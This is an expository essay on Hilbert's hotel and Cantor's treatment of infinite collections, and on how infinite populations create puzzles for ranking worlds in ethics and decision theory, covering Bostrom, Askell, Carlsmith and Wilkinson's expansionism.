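# Hilbert's hotel and infinity puzzles in ethics and decision theory

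## What does Hilbert's hotel show about infinite collections?

Hilbert's hotel is a thought experiment about a hotel with infinitely many rooms, all full, that can still take new guests by moving the existing ones between rooms. The German mathematician David Hilbert devised it for lectures at the University of Göttingen in the 1920s to show how infinite collections differ from finite ones. Philosophers, theologians and cosmologists have since used it too. It matters for ethics and decision theory because, on a common view, one outcome is better than another if the people in it have more total welfare. If the universe contains infinitely many people, that total behaves as oddly as the hotel does, and for the same reasons.

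### Moving the guests

Hilbert's hotel has rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and each room has one guest. A new guest arrives. The manager of a full finite hotel would have to turn her away, but this manager asks every guest to move up by one room. The guest in room 1 goes to room 2, and in general the guest in room n goes to room n+1. Everyone has somewhere to go because there is no last room, and room 1 is now free. The manager can also fit in ten new guests by asking everyone to move from room n to room n+10.

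To fit infinitely many new guests, the manager moves each current guest from room n to room 2n. Moving everyone up by infinitely many rooms would not work, because every room number is finite. The current guests now fill rooms 2, 4, 6 and so on, leaving every odd-numbered room empty. The first newcomer takes room 1, the second takes room 3, and the kth takes room 2k−1.

Both moves depend on a way of comparing sizes without counting. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton explains it with a lecture room. If every person has a chair and no chair is empty, there are as many people as chairs, however many that is. In such a one-to-one pairing, or bijection, every member of each collection has exactly one partner in the other. Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite collections in the 1870s, used pairing to compare infinite collections as well. A collection is countably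 infinite if its members pair one to one with the counting numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on. The manager's first move pairs all the rooms with the rooms from 2 upwards, and the second pairs all the rooms with the even-numbered ones. By Cantor's measure, there are as many even numbers as counting numbers.

A permutation is a one-to-one pairing of a collection with itself. In the hotel, this means guests change rooms and every room is full again afterwards. For example, the guests in rooms 1 and 2 might swap, those in rooms 3 and 4 might swap, and so on down the corridor. A permutation only changes who sleeps where, which is harmless with finitely many guests but can cause problems with infinitely many.

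The hotel can also accommodate the passengers from infinitely many buses, each carrying infinitely many people. In the online encyclopedia MathWorld's solution, the existing guests first move into the odd-numbered rooms. The passenger in seat s of bus b then goes to room 2<sup>b</sup>(2s−1), so the passenger in seat 3 of bus 2 goes to room 20. Every even number can be written in this form in exactly one way, so no one shares a room and no room is empty. Some infinite collections are still too large for the hotel. If there is a guest for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, any assignment of guests to rooms will leave someone out. One such guest is the one whose sequence differs from the room 1 guest's in the first place, from the room 2 guest's in the second place, and so on.

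### Why this is not a contradiction

In a finite hotel, "every room has a guest" implies "no further guest can have a room", but in an infinite hotel it doesn't. The first statement is about the present arrangement, while the second is about every arrangement the manager could make. People who meet the hotel for the first time often feel that it must contain a mistake because they treat the two statements as one.

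The phrase "as many" similarly has two senses. In one sense, there are fewer even numbers than counting numbers, since the counting numbers include all the even numbers and others too. In the pairing sense, there are equally many. The two senses always agree for finite collections, so we don't need to distinguish them in ordinary speech. In *On the infinite*, Hilbert (1926) listed theorems that hold for finite collections but do not carry over to infinite ones without restriction. They include the rule that a part is smaller than the whole and the freedom to add numbers in any order.

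In *Paradoxes of the Infinitely Large*, the philosopher of science Norton says the mainstream view in mathematics is that the hotel only seems contradictory. He also mentions a respectable minority, the finitists, who accept processes that can always go one step further but distrust infinite collections that exist all at once. They object to the hotel's existence, but if the hotel is granted, the manager's arithmetic is correct.

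### Guests who leave, and totals that depend on order

Departures are stranger than arrivals, because equally many guests can leave in two cases and different numbers remain. If all the guests in even-numbered rooms check out, infinitely many remain, in rooms 1, 3, 5 and so on. If instead the guests in rooms 4, 5, 6 and so on check out, only three remain. Equally many guests leave in each case because the vacated rooms can be paired one to one, room 2 with room 4, room 4 with room 5, room 6 with room 6, and in general room 2k with room k+3. The blogger exapologist (2010), in *Fourth Version*, sets out this pair of cases as an argument that an infinite hotel is impossible, on the ground that taking away the same amount cannot leave different amounts.

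For finite collections that principle is true. For infinite ones, knowing how many people leave is not enough to work out how many stay, because that also depends on who left. Mathematicians therefore leave "infinity minus infinity" undefined when they measure size by pairing. *Infinity minus infinity* (2013), a short reply to defenders of the impossibility argument, argues that they wrongly infer "these guests could not leave" from "this subtraction has no defined result". That seems right, since each departure has a definite outcome even though the two sizes alone do not determine it. Some other systems of infinite numbers do allow subtraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) describes one, the hyperreal numbers, in which infinitely large numbers obey the usual laws of arithmetic, but these are not Cantor's numbers and serve a different purpose.

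Money can be shifted between accounts the way the hotel's guests are shifted between rooms. Norton imagines infinitely many bank accounts, all empty but able to go into overdraft. At the same moment, account 2 sends a dollar to account 1, account 3 sends one to account 2, and so on. Account 1 ends up with a dollar, and every other account stays at zero because it sends a dollar and receives one. No single transfer creates any money. With finitely many accounts, the last one would be left a dollar in debt, but here there is no last account.

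Sums raise a further difficulty, because their value can depend on the order of adding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simple case in the essay *On infinite ethics*. Take infinitely many +2s and infinitely many −1s, and keep a running total:

| Order, repeated for ever | Running total | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, … | swings between 0 and 2 |
| +2, −1 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … | grows without limit |
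| +2, −1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, … | falls without limit |

All three orders contain the same numbers, although the last may seem to contain more −1s. Each order uses every +2 and every −1 exactly once and reaches each number after finitely many steps. If the numbers are placed in the hotel, one to a room, a permutation of the rooms turns any of the three orders into any other. If the numbers stand for how well people's lives go, moving people between rooms changes the running total of welfare without changing anyone's life.

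The order of an infinite sum can matter even when its terms shrink toward zero. The running total of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 and so on settles down to about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8, the same terms settle down to half as much. The nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that if a series settles down only because its positive and negative terms offset each other, its terms can be rearranged to approach any number or to grow without limit. To reach a chosen number, one adds positive terms until the total passes it, then negative terms until the total drops below it, and repeats. Enough terms of each sign always remain to cross the number again, and the overshoots shrink because the terms do.

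In *A Puzzle about Sums*, Lee asks what this could mean for real things, using the example of a scale that holds infinitely many iron balls, weighing 1 kilogram, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and infinitely many balloons that lift 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. Lee points out that the theorem is secure, but that it is very hard to believe the weight of the whole collection depends on the order in which someone weighs the pieces.

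The difficulty is greater for people because, unlike moments in time, they have no natural order. It is therefore unclear which order of adding would be right. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) conclude in *Infinite Utilitarianism* that a finite total for infinitely many people exists only if every order of adding gives the same finite result. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on passes this test, since it adds up to 1 in any order. The +2s and −1s fail it, and so does Riemann's kind of series. Some gambles have the same problem because their expected value depends on the order in which one adds up the prizes.

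### Where the hotel came from, and three uses of it

For decades people attached Hilbert's name to the hotel without knowing where he had described it. The historian of science Kragh (2014), in *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel*, had at first concluded that the physicist George Gamow invented it. He withdrew that claim after a colleague, Tilman Sauer, told him about Hilbert's Göttingen lectures on the infinite from the winter semester of 1924–25. Hilbert's assistant Lothar Nordheim had written up the lectures, but they weren't published until 2013. They contain both of the manager's moves and a second version of the story, in which a lady arrives at an infinite dance party where every gentleman already has a partner. Lamm (2025), in *An Episode in The Old Mathematical Intelligencer*, reprints Hilbert's German sentence about the single new guest and gives the same academic year.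 Kragh's abstract gives the date as January 1924, but a section heading and his conclusion give January 1925, which fits the semester.

Hilbert did not consider the example very important. He left it out of his June 1925 lecture in Münster on the same subject, so it is missing from the famous paper that followed. The only trace Kragh found from the next two decades is an exercise in a 1938 German calculus textbook by Otto Haupt and Georg Aumann, about how a full infinite hotel can take infinitely many more guests. The exercise does not mention Hilbert. Gamow then told the story in his popular 1947 book *One, Two, Three ... Infinity*. He had spent the summer of 1928 in Göttingen and very likely heard it there. He credited it to Hilbert, but his source was a joke reference to an unwritten volume of "Hilbert stories", which made the attribution harder for later readers to take seriously.

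Hilbert and Gamow drew nearly opposite conclusions. Hilbert admired Cantor's theory and defended it against its critics, but he held that the infinite is "nowhere to be found in reality". He argued from physics that nothing in nature divides without end, because matter consists of atoms and energy comes in quanta, and that space could be finite, as Einstein had shown. He used the hotel only to explain what infinite collections are like, not to support this argument. Part of the physics now supports him less, because cosmologists treat whether space is finite as an open question.

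Gamow believed that space is infinite, and he used the hotel to make the idea seem harmless. In *The Creation of the Universe* (1952) he compared infinite space to the hotel, saying that such a space can hold any amount of matter, packed tightly or spread thin, and can expand or contract without running out of room. The comparison removes one worry about an infinite universe, that it makes no sense, but it isn't evidence that the universe is infinite.

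The third use is theological. Since 1979 the American philosopher and Christian apologist William Lane Craig has used the hotel to argue that the past had a beginning, as a step towards showing that a creator exists. On his podcast Reasonable Faith, Craig reasons that a universe without a beginning would have had infinitely many past events. But he thinks a real hotel with infinitely many guests would be absurd, especially when the guests start checking out, and he blames the absurdity on the infinite number alone. He concludes that there cannot have been infinitely many past events. Landon Hedrick replied in 2014 that the argument has no force against presentists, who believe that only the present exists and who include Craig. Loke (2014), in *No heartbreak at Hilbert's Hotel*, tried to repair the argument by imagining a builder who has been adding rooms, and a "customer generator" that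 has been adding guests, at regular intervals for as long as time has existed. If the past had no beginning, infinitely many rooms and guests would exist now.

Morriston (2010) raises a different objection in *Beginningless Past, Endless Future, and the Actual Infinite*. He notes that guests can change rooms, but nobody can move past events. Craig answered that it is enough to imagine the guests elsewhere, even in a hotel whose rooms have no doors. Morriston grants this for the sake of argument and turns to the future. Suppose God has decreed that two angels will take turns praising him, a minute each, forever. God could have added infinitely many praises by a third angel. He could also have removed infinitely many praises, leaving four if he stopped both angels after the fourth praise, or infinitely many if he silenced only one of them. These are the same "absurdities" as in the hotel, yet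 hardly anyone thinks an endless future is impossible, and Craig doesn't either. Craig replies that a future series is only potentially infinite, always growing and never complete. Morriston then asks how many praises the angels will say, given that God has already settled each one, and he sees no answer except infinitely many. He is inclined to accept that infinite collections have different properties from finite ones.

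## Why does rearranging people upset judgements about their total welfare?

### Infinitarian paralysis

Infinite populations cause trouble for the view that more total welfare makes an outcome better, even before anyone moves. Suppose infinitely many people are already happy. Making one more person happy doesn't change the number of happy people, just as adding a guest to Hilbert's hotel doesn't change the number of guests. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that if total welfare is already infinite, and a person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, nothing anyone does changes the total. Judged by total welfare, ending world hunger is then no better than causing a famine, a result Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

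His argument concerns worlds he calls canonically infinite. Such a world contains infinitely many things whose value is at least some fixed positive amount, and infinitely many whose disvalue is at least that amount. The things could be lives, experiences or whole societies. The fixed amount rules out goods that shrink so quickly that their total stays finite. The goods therefore add up to infinity and so do the bads, which leaves the net total undefined.

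Using average welfare instead doesn't help, because one person's gain doesn't change the average across infinitely many people. Bostrom adds that views combining welfare with duties to particular people also face a problem, because their requirement to increase welfare stops giving any guidance. Paralysis doesn't require certainty that the world is infinite. An expected total weights each possible total by its probability, so any real chance of infinite goods and bads makes both expected amounts infinite, whatever one does.

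Bostrom thought in 2011 that the evidence favoured an infinite world, though he called cosmology's conclusions tentative. Askell's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), reviews the evidence up to that year. In the standard model of cosmology, a space with zero or negative curvature is infinite unless it joins up with itself in some unusual way. Data from the WMAP and Planck satellites strongly suggested that the part of the universe we can observe is flat, meaning it has zero curvature, but a large enough finite universe could look flat too. Askell finds stronger support in eternal inflation, a theory on which the early universe expanded extremely fast and stopped doing so only in separate pockets. The expansion continues elsewhere and keeps producing new pockets, each of which may be infinite. If people have some fixed chance of arising in any large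 enough region, an infinite universe should contain infinitely many of them.

An obvious reply to paralysis is to count the difference an act makes and ignore the total. If everyone in an infinite population has welfare 1, and an act raises ten of them to 2, it adds 10. Carlsmith gives this reply in *On infinite ethics*: "Size of drop, not size of bucket." Bostrom considers a similar proposal and objects that it requires people to do good even when this does not make the world better. That seems a minor drawback, since one can say that a world is better than another when the differences between them, person by person, add up to a positive number.

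Infinite differences are a more serious problem. Bostrom points out that nobody should be certain that their acts have only finite effects, because current physics may be wrong. He adds that a small chance of affecting infinitely many people is enough to leave the expected difference undefined. Suppose an act gives 2 units of welfare to each of infinitely many people and takes 1 unit from each of infinitely many others. The differences are then +2s and −1s, the same numbers whose running total swings, grows or falls depending on the order in which they are added. Counting differences works for good deeds with finite effects, but here it requires an order, as the total did.

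### Hotel Hilbert

Perhaps we could order people by their positions. Bostrom tests this with an example he calls Hotel Hilbert, in which every room has one guest, whose welfare is either 1 or 0. In the first world, the guests' welfare repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 for ever from room to room, and in the second it repeats 1, 0, 0. The total welfare in the first 300 rooms is 200 in the first world and 100 in the second, and the gap keeps growing as more rooms are counted. Most people would probably say that the first world is better, and so would expansionists, who compare the welfare inside ever larger regions.

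But the guests in the 1, 0, 0 world can produce the other pattern just by changing rooms:

| Guests | Rooms before | Rooms after |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1, 4, 7, 10, … | 1, 2, 4, 5, … |
| Unhappy | 2, 3, 5, 6, … | 3, 6, 9, 12, … |

The unhappy guests now fill every third room and the happy guests fill the rest. The same guests are there, one to a room, and each is as happy or unhappy as before. Anyone who ranks the 1, 1, 0 world higher must accept that a world can improve without getting better for anyone. Bostrom notes that this conflicts directly with classical utilitarianism, but says some people might accept it as a minor concession, because they could still give everyone equal status and add up welfare in the usual way for finite populations.

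Suppose instead that the guests stay where they are, and those in rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on become happy. The corridor again changes from 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, but this time infinitely many people gain and nobody loses, which looks like a clear improvement. We therefore can't judge from the pattern of welfare alone whether anything got better. We also need to know who has which level, and two attractive principles conflict over whether that should matter.

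### Pareto against Neutrality

According to Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for some and worse for none, then the first is better. According to Neutrality, two worlds are equally good if their people can be paired one-to-one so that partners have equal welfare. Under Neutrality, it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, so a world where Alice has welfare 1 and Bob has 2 is as good as one where Alice has 2 and Bob has 1. With finitely many people, the two principles cannot conflict, because helping some and harming none raises total welfare, while pairing people at equal welfare is possible only if the totals are the same.

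Van Liedekerke showed in 1995 that they do conflict when the population is infinite. In the version of his case in *On infinite ethics*, the same people exist in both worlds:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth person happy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Every second person happy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

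Pareto implies that the world with every second person happy is better, because persons 3, 7, 11 and so on gain and nobody loses. But we can also pair the happy people of the two worlds in order: person 1 with person 1, person 5 with person 3, person 9 with person 5, and so on. We can pair the unhappy people in the same way: 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 6, 6 with 8, and so on. Everyone then has exactly one partner with equal welfare, so Neutrality implies that the worlds are equally good. The worlds can't be equally good if one is better, so at least one of the principles is false.

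In 1999, Hamkins and Montero found a case in which everybody gains. There is one person for every whole number, including the negative ones, and person i has welfare i. Everyone then gains 1 unit, which is an improvement by Pareto. But person i−1 now has the welfare that person i had before, so person 4, for example, now has 5, as person 5 did. This pairing matches everyone at equal welfare, so by Neutrality nothing has improved. Neutrality also implies that taking a million units from everyone would make no difference.

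Carlsmith's impression is that most people who work on this give up Neutrality. He understands why, since it is hard to say what ethics is for if helping infinitely many people without making anyone worse off is not an improvement. Neutrality also has the bad consequence that if infinitely many people already exist at −1, creating infinitely many more at −1 would make the world no worse. Carlsmith still finds Neutrality appealing when he compares the Hamkins and Montero worlds, because the distribution of welfare looks the same in both.

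### A weaker kind of impartiality

We can give up Neutrality without favouring some people over others. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, propose a weaker requirement called Permutation Invariance, under which the ranking of two worlds stays the same if we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. In the example of Alice and Bob again, if the world where Alice has 1 and Bob has 2 were better than the world where they have the reverse, swapping them in both worlds would make the second better than the first, which is a contradiction. So neither world is better. Neutrality also makes them equally good, while Permutation Invariance allows them to be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

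Permutation Invariance is compatible with Pareto because, if we rearrange the people in the same way in both of Van Liedekerke's worlds, whoever takes person 3's place gains and nobody loses. Goodman and Lederman point out that a ranking based on Pareto alone gives no one special treatment, yet violates Neutrality. This is a good reason to think that Neutrality requires more than impartiality.

Even so, Pareto and Permutation Invariance together rule out a complete ranking of worlds. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof, and they credit the result to Askell. With numbered people, it can run on three worlds:

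- In the odd world, persons 1, 3, 5 and so on have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0.
- In the even world, persons 2, 4, 6 and so on have 1 and everyone else has 0.
- In the sparse world, only persons 1, 5, 9 and so on have 1.

Swapping person 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns the odd and even worlds into each other, so neither can be better. If they were equally good, the even world would be better than the sparse world, because the odd world is better than the sparse world by Pareto. But swapping persons 1, 5, 9 and so on with persons 2, 4, 6 and so on, while leaving persons 3, 7, 11 and so on alone, turns the even and sparse worlds into each other. The sparse world would then also have to be better than the even world, which is impossible. The odd and even worlds are therefore not equally good either, so they are incomparable.

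### Askell's four worlds

Askell's own argument covers worlds with many levels of welfare, and worlds whose populations differ. It rests on four axioms:

- **Pareto**, as above.
- **Transitivity:** if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- **The Permutation Principle:** for any two worlds and any one-to-one reassignment of their people to roles, there are two further worlds exactly like them except for who has which role.
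- **Qualitativeness:** if two pairs of worlds differ only in who has which role, the same ranking holds within each pair.

The Permutation Principle guarantees that the rearranged worlds exist, and Qualitativeness guarantees that rearranging does not affect the ranking. Together they can replace Permutation Invariance in the argument.

In one of her examples, three infinite groups, A, B and C, have welfare 1, 3 and 7 in world w1, and 7, 4 and 1 in world w2. Askell splits A into two infinite groups, A1 and A2. There are as many people in A2 as in C, so they can trade roles one for one. The trade turns w1 into w3 and w2 into w4:

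| Group | Welfare in w1 | Welfare in w2 | Welfare in w3 | Welfare in w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose that w1 is at least as good as w2. Then, by Qualitativeness, w3 is at least as good as w4. By Pareto, w2 is better than w3 and w4 is better than w1, since in each case A1 and B do better and nobody does worse. So w1 is at least as good as w2, which is better than w3, which is at least as good as w4, which is better than w1. By Transitivity, w1 would be better than itself, which is impossible. Hence w1 is not at least as good as w2.

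The assumption that w2 is at least as good as w1 also fails. This time C is split into C1 and C2, and B trades with C1 and A with C2. For A, B, C1 and C2 in that order, w1 (1, 3, 7, 7) becomes w5 (7, 7, 3, 1), and w2 (7, 4, 1, 1) becomes w6 (1, 1, 4, 7). If w2 is at least as good as w1, then w6 is at least as good as w5. But by Pareto, w1 is better than w6 and w5 is better than w2, which creates the same kind of circle. Since neither w1 nor w2 can be at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

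No finite population could go through both trades, because the first requires at least as many people in A as in C, and the second requires as many in C as in A and B together. Infinite groups can meet both conditions, for the same reason that the hotel's guests fit into its even-numbered rooms.

Askell concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, including some that seem easy to rank. For example, suppose two endless chains of islands have entirely different inhabitants, with three happy people and one miserable person on each island of the first chain, and one happy person and three miserable people on each island of the second. By her axioms, neither chain is better. To show how rarely Pareto ranks two worlds, she imagines two people who each toss a coin infinitely many times. A player wins a round by getting heads when the other gets tails. Finding that Pareto ranks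 two worlds is like finding that one of the players never lost a round.

The coin comparison treats everyone's welfare in the two worlds as independent, but worlds that differ only through one person's choice may be much more alike. Askell accepts that if all our acts have finite effects, we can still rank their outcomes by adding up the differences. The incomparability matters for choices that have, or might have, infinite effects.

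### The cost of accepting incomparability

If worlds with different people can be incomparable, a person can lose money through a series of trades that each seem reasonable. In Carlsmith's example, someone is about to create a world in which person i has welfare i. For a dollar, they can instead create a world in which everyone has 1 more, and they gladly pay. They are then offered a swap of this improved world for one with the same pattern of welfare but entirely different people. The new world looks as good as the improved world and also as good as the original, but it can't equal both, because the improved world is better than the original. Defenders of Pareto therefore usually call the new world incomparable with each. That makes the swap permissible, and they accept it. They are then offered the original world in exchange for the new one, which is also permissible. If they accept, they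 are back with the original world and have lost a dollar. They could avoid this by refusing one of the swaps, but Carlsmith objects that they would then be acting as if the new world were worse than one of the others, which they don't believe.

Askell's puzzles about permissible acts are more worrying. Suppose someone can cure fifty sick people or leave them sick, and is 90% confident that the world is finite. If it is infinite, the choice will also affect infinitely many later people. Call curing act a and leaving them sick act b. Acts c and d are just like a and b, except that the later people have changed roles:

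| Act | The fifty, if the world is finite | Group Y1, if infinite | Group Y2, if infinite | Group Z, if infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cure) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b (leave sick) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c (cure) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d (leave sick) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the choice is between a and b, surely a is permissible and b is wrong. If so, c must be permissible when the alternative is d, because only the people's identities differ. Askell then adds a principle, No Infinite Risks, on which an act is wrong if it might leave infinitely many people worse off than the alternative would and has no chance of leaving infinitely many better off. Because of group Y2, this makes c wrong when the alternative is b, and a wrong when the alternative is d. So a is right when the alternative is b, b when it is c, c when it is d, and d when it is a. If permissibility can't be circular in this way, it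 was a mistake to say that curing people is permissible and leaving them sick is wrong. The same argument works if b is torturing fifty healthy people. It doesn't matter whether the reason for condemning b is welfare, duty or virtue, so people who reject utilitarianism face the puzzle too.

No Infinite Risks is questionable because it lets even the smallest chance of infinite harm override any finite duty. Askell defends it with the case of stealing a key to stop someone who intends a mass shooting, but the danger in that case is obvious, so it does not show that tiny chances should count for so much. She also gives a version of the puzzle in which the effects are known and infinite. It uses six acts and needs only the principle that it is wrong to leave infinitely many people worse off when nobody benefits, which is much harder to deny.

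### The cost of giving up an axiom

Giving up Transitivity would break the circle, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Perhaps the arrangement of people in space matters only when Pareto doesn't rank the worlds. Askell replies that the arrangement no longer seems to matter once we see that w3 and w4 are just w1 and w2 with the roles changed. There is also a practical problem. If w1 were better than w2, each of the four worlds would be worse than one of the others, so anyone choosing among them would have to pick one that was worse than another available world.

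Some philosophers would reject the Permutation Principle because they think people have some features essentially. If nobody could have had different parents, for example, two people can't always trade roles. Askell answers that impossible worlds can still be better or worse. If John is happy in one world and miserable in another, we don't stop judging the first to be better when we learn that he has different parents in the second. Also, if parentage is morally irrelevant, the people in the argument can keep their own parents and trade only what matters morally, and many pairs of worlds would still be incomparable.

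Without Qualitativeness, the value of a world could depend on which people are in which roles. For instance, one could rank worlds by how happy Barack Obama is. Askell considers this plainly unfair, and she sees no sensible way to base a ranking of infinite worlds on who is who.

Finally, one could give up Pareto, perhaps because experiences matter and it makes no difference who has them. Derek Parfit defended such a view. But suppose infinitely many people each live for one good day, and the same people could each have lived for 100,000 good days. The number of good days is the same infinity either way, so someone who counts only experiences needs another reason to prefer the longer lives. The usual way to get more definite rankings is to let the position of welfare in space and time count, as the room numbers did in Hotel Hilbert. Moving happy people closer together would then improve the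 world, even though none of them would be happier. Askell doubts that position could start to matter just because the world is infinite, but she concedes that giving up Pareto may be the least bad option.

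## Can infinite worlds be ranked, and at what price?

### People or moments

If the position of welfare matters, we have to decide whether to assign welfare to people or to places and times. With finitely many people the choice makes no difference. Askell imagines five people who each have 10 units of welfare a year for 50 years. Adding year by year gives 50 times 50, and adding person by person gives 5 times 500, so the total is 2,500 either way. In 1995 the philosopher James Cain described an infinite case in which the two methods give different results. Immortal people live at fixed points throughout an infinite space, and a sphere one foot across starts growing by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers and everyone outside it is happy. In a second world, the people inside are happy and those outside suffer.

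Carlsmith's version in *On infinite ethics* puts the people in a line. This is the zone of suffering:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Day 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Day 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | … |

The zone of happiness is the same table with every sign reversed. The zone of suffering looks better if we compare the two worlds by rows, one day at a time, because on every day only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. But it looks far worse if we compare them by columns, one person at a time, because each person has a finite number of happy days followed by endless sad ones. Carlsmith prefers the zone of happiness, partly because he would rather live there. His preference is hard to dispute, since everyone who is happy on a given day in the zone of suffering will eventually become sad forever.

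The conflict arises even if no one is immortal. Askell supposes that the same infinitely many people will grow from frozen embryos, either three per generation with welfare 1 each or one per generation with welfare 2 each. The first plan gives every generation a higher total welfare (3 rather than 2) but leaves every person worse off.

### Expansionism

Despite such cases, several philosophers count welfare by place, because places have a fixed arrangement and people don't. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed the leading theory of this kind, expansionism, in 1997, and Arntzenius adapted it to uncertain choices in 2014. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, gives a simple version before strengthening it. Pick any point in space and time, draw a ball around it, and add up the welfare inside the ball in each world. Then let the ball grow. World 1 is better than world 2 if, for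 every starting point P, there is some radius r₀ beyond which world 1 stays ahead:

Σ (V₁(x) − V₂(x)) > 0 for every r > r₀

Here V₁(x) and V₂(x) are the welfare at point x in the two worlds, and the sum covers all points within distance r of P. If the difference is zero at every large enough radius, the worlds are equally good. In all other cases, the rule does not rank the worlds.

In Hotel Hilbert, the rule prefers a corridor that repeats 1, 1, 0 to one that repeats 1, 0, 0, because the first is n happy guests ahead after 3n rooms. But the lead has to last. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* compares a world with one happy life at every point of an endless row, all at time 0, with a world that has such a row at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, but none at time 0. If we count outward from a point in the row at time 0, the single row leads by 5 lives to 4 at radius 2,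 but trails by 7 to 11 at radius 3 and by 21 to 148 at radius 10. It never catches up, so the rule prefers the world with repeated rows.

Vallentyne and Kagan's rule could in principle use some other arrangement, such as people's heights or the alphabetical order of their names. Wilkinson objects that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people of nearly any given height, so the totals would be infinite from the start. By contrast, a finite region of space and time can hold only finitely many brains, and therefore only a finite amount of pleasure.

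### Why place might matter

Wilkinson's main argument is that counting by people leaves too many choices without an answer. In his example, Firing Line, infinitely many people stand in a row, and someone must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. Surely it is better to let every fifth person be killed. But some people die only under that option, so Pareto doesn't rank the two, and Askell's argument then implies that they are incomparable. Wilkinson can accept a moral theory that doesn't rank exotic pairs of worlds, but he thinks it must be able to compare the outcomes of any choice that someone will actually face.

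He also denies that expansionism is unfair to anyone. Under his rule, swapping the welfare at any finite number of places leaves a world exactly as good, so nobody counts for less because they live far away. Impartiality requires us not to care which of two equally large groups benefits, but "equally large" has more than one meaning for infinite groups. The group containing every second person is as large as the group containing every fifth if we pair their members one to one, but larger if we compare density, meaning how often members appear along the line.

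This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, but a less convincing explanation of why density matters. Fewer deaths seem better in Firing Line because fewer people die, not because the bodies lie further apart. Expansionism gives the right answer by measuring the spacing, but rearranging the line would change the spacing without saving anyone. Wilkinson himself finds it "a little strange" to say that a group of people gets larger when its members move, which is one reason he treats places, not people, as the locations of value.

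### Better for nobody

Askell builds a pair of worlds, Balmy and Blustery, to show what this can lead to. Both consist of the same endless chain of islands with four people on each, and both contain the same people, in three infinite groups:

| Group | In Balmy | In Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy, three on every island | happy, one on every odd-numbered island |
| Y | miserable, one on every odd-numbered island | happy, one on every even-numbered island |
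| Z | miserable, one on every even-numbered island | miserable, three on every island |

Each island has three happy people in Balmy and only one in Blustery, so expansionism ranks Balmy higher. But everyone in X and Z fares the same in both worlds, and everyone in Y is happy only in Blustery. The world that expansionism ranks higher is therefore worse for infinitely many people and better for none. Askell considers this a convincing refutation. Wilkinson accepts that his view conflicts with Pareto for people, though not when only finitely many people change position. He thinks having no answer in Firing Line would be worse.

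Smaller movements also cause problems. Suppose infinitely many happy planets stand in an evenly spaced row, and someone shortens every gap by an inch. Any large enough ball now contains more planets than before, so on this view the world has improved, even though life on the planets is unchanged. The number of extra planets grows without limit as the ball expands, so the improvement would outweigh even the destruction of a million planets. Carlsmith lists sensitivity to "arbitrary and/or intuitively irrelevant things" among the usual faults of theories in this area, and the spacing of planets seems a clear example.

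In other cases the simple version of expansionism gives no ranking. Wilkinson imagines a family that will celebrate Christmas in the same house for ever, unless one generation moves the celebration to a new address. Moving removes some welfare at the old address every year and adds the same amount at the new one. From a starting point nearer the old address, the growing ball reaches each year's loss just before the matching gain, so the running difference alternates between −1 and 0 for ever. The rule therefore can't rank the two worlds as equally good, even if the new address is a millimetre away.

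Unpredictable consequences are a bigger problem for the simple rule. In another of Wilkinson's cases, Rita can either finish a paper that will save some number of lives or watch television. Her choice will slightly change when other people meet and conceive children, and so change who exists for the rest of time. If the later differences are random and as likely to be good as bad, the running difference between the worlds is a random walk, which is certain to keep returning to zero however many lives Rita saves at the start. Neither world therefore stays ahead permanently. Most real choices probably have consequences of this kind, so the simple rule has the same fault for which Wilkinson rejects Pareto for people.

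He argues that a stronger rule can handle these cases. As Wilkinson restates it in the later paper, the rule multiplies each difference by the distance the ball grows before the difference next changes, then adds the results. One world is better if this sum grows without limit, and the worlds are equally good if it stays within fixed bounds.

### Matching places across worlds

To compare the welfare "at the same place" in two worlds, we need to know which places correspond. Wilkinson matches places by their distance from events that both worlds share, such as the signing of Magna Carta. This works for the outcomes of a single choice because they share a past, but it may not rank worlds with no common history.

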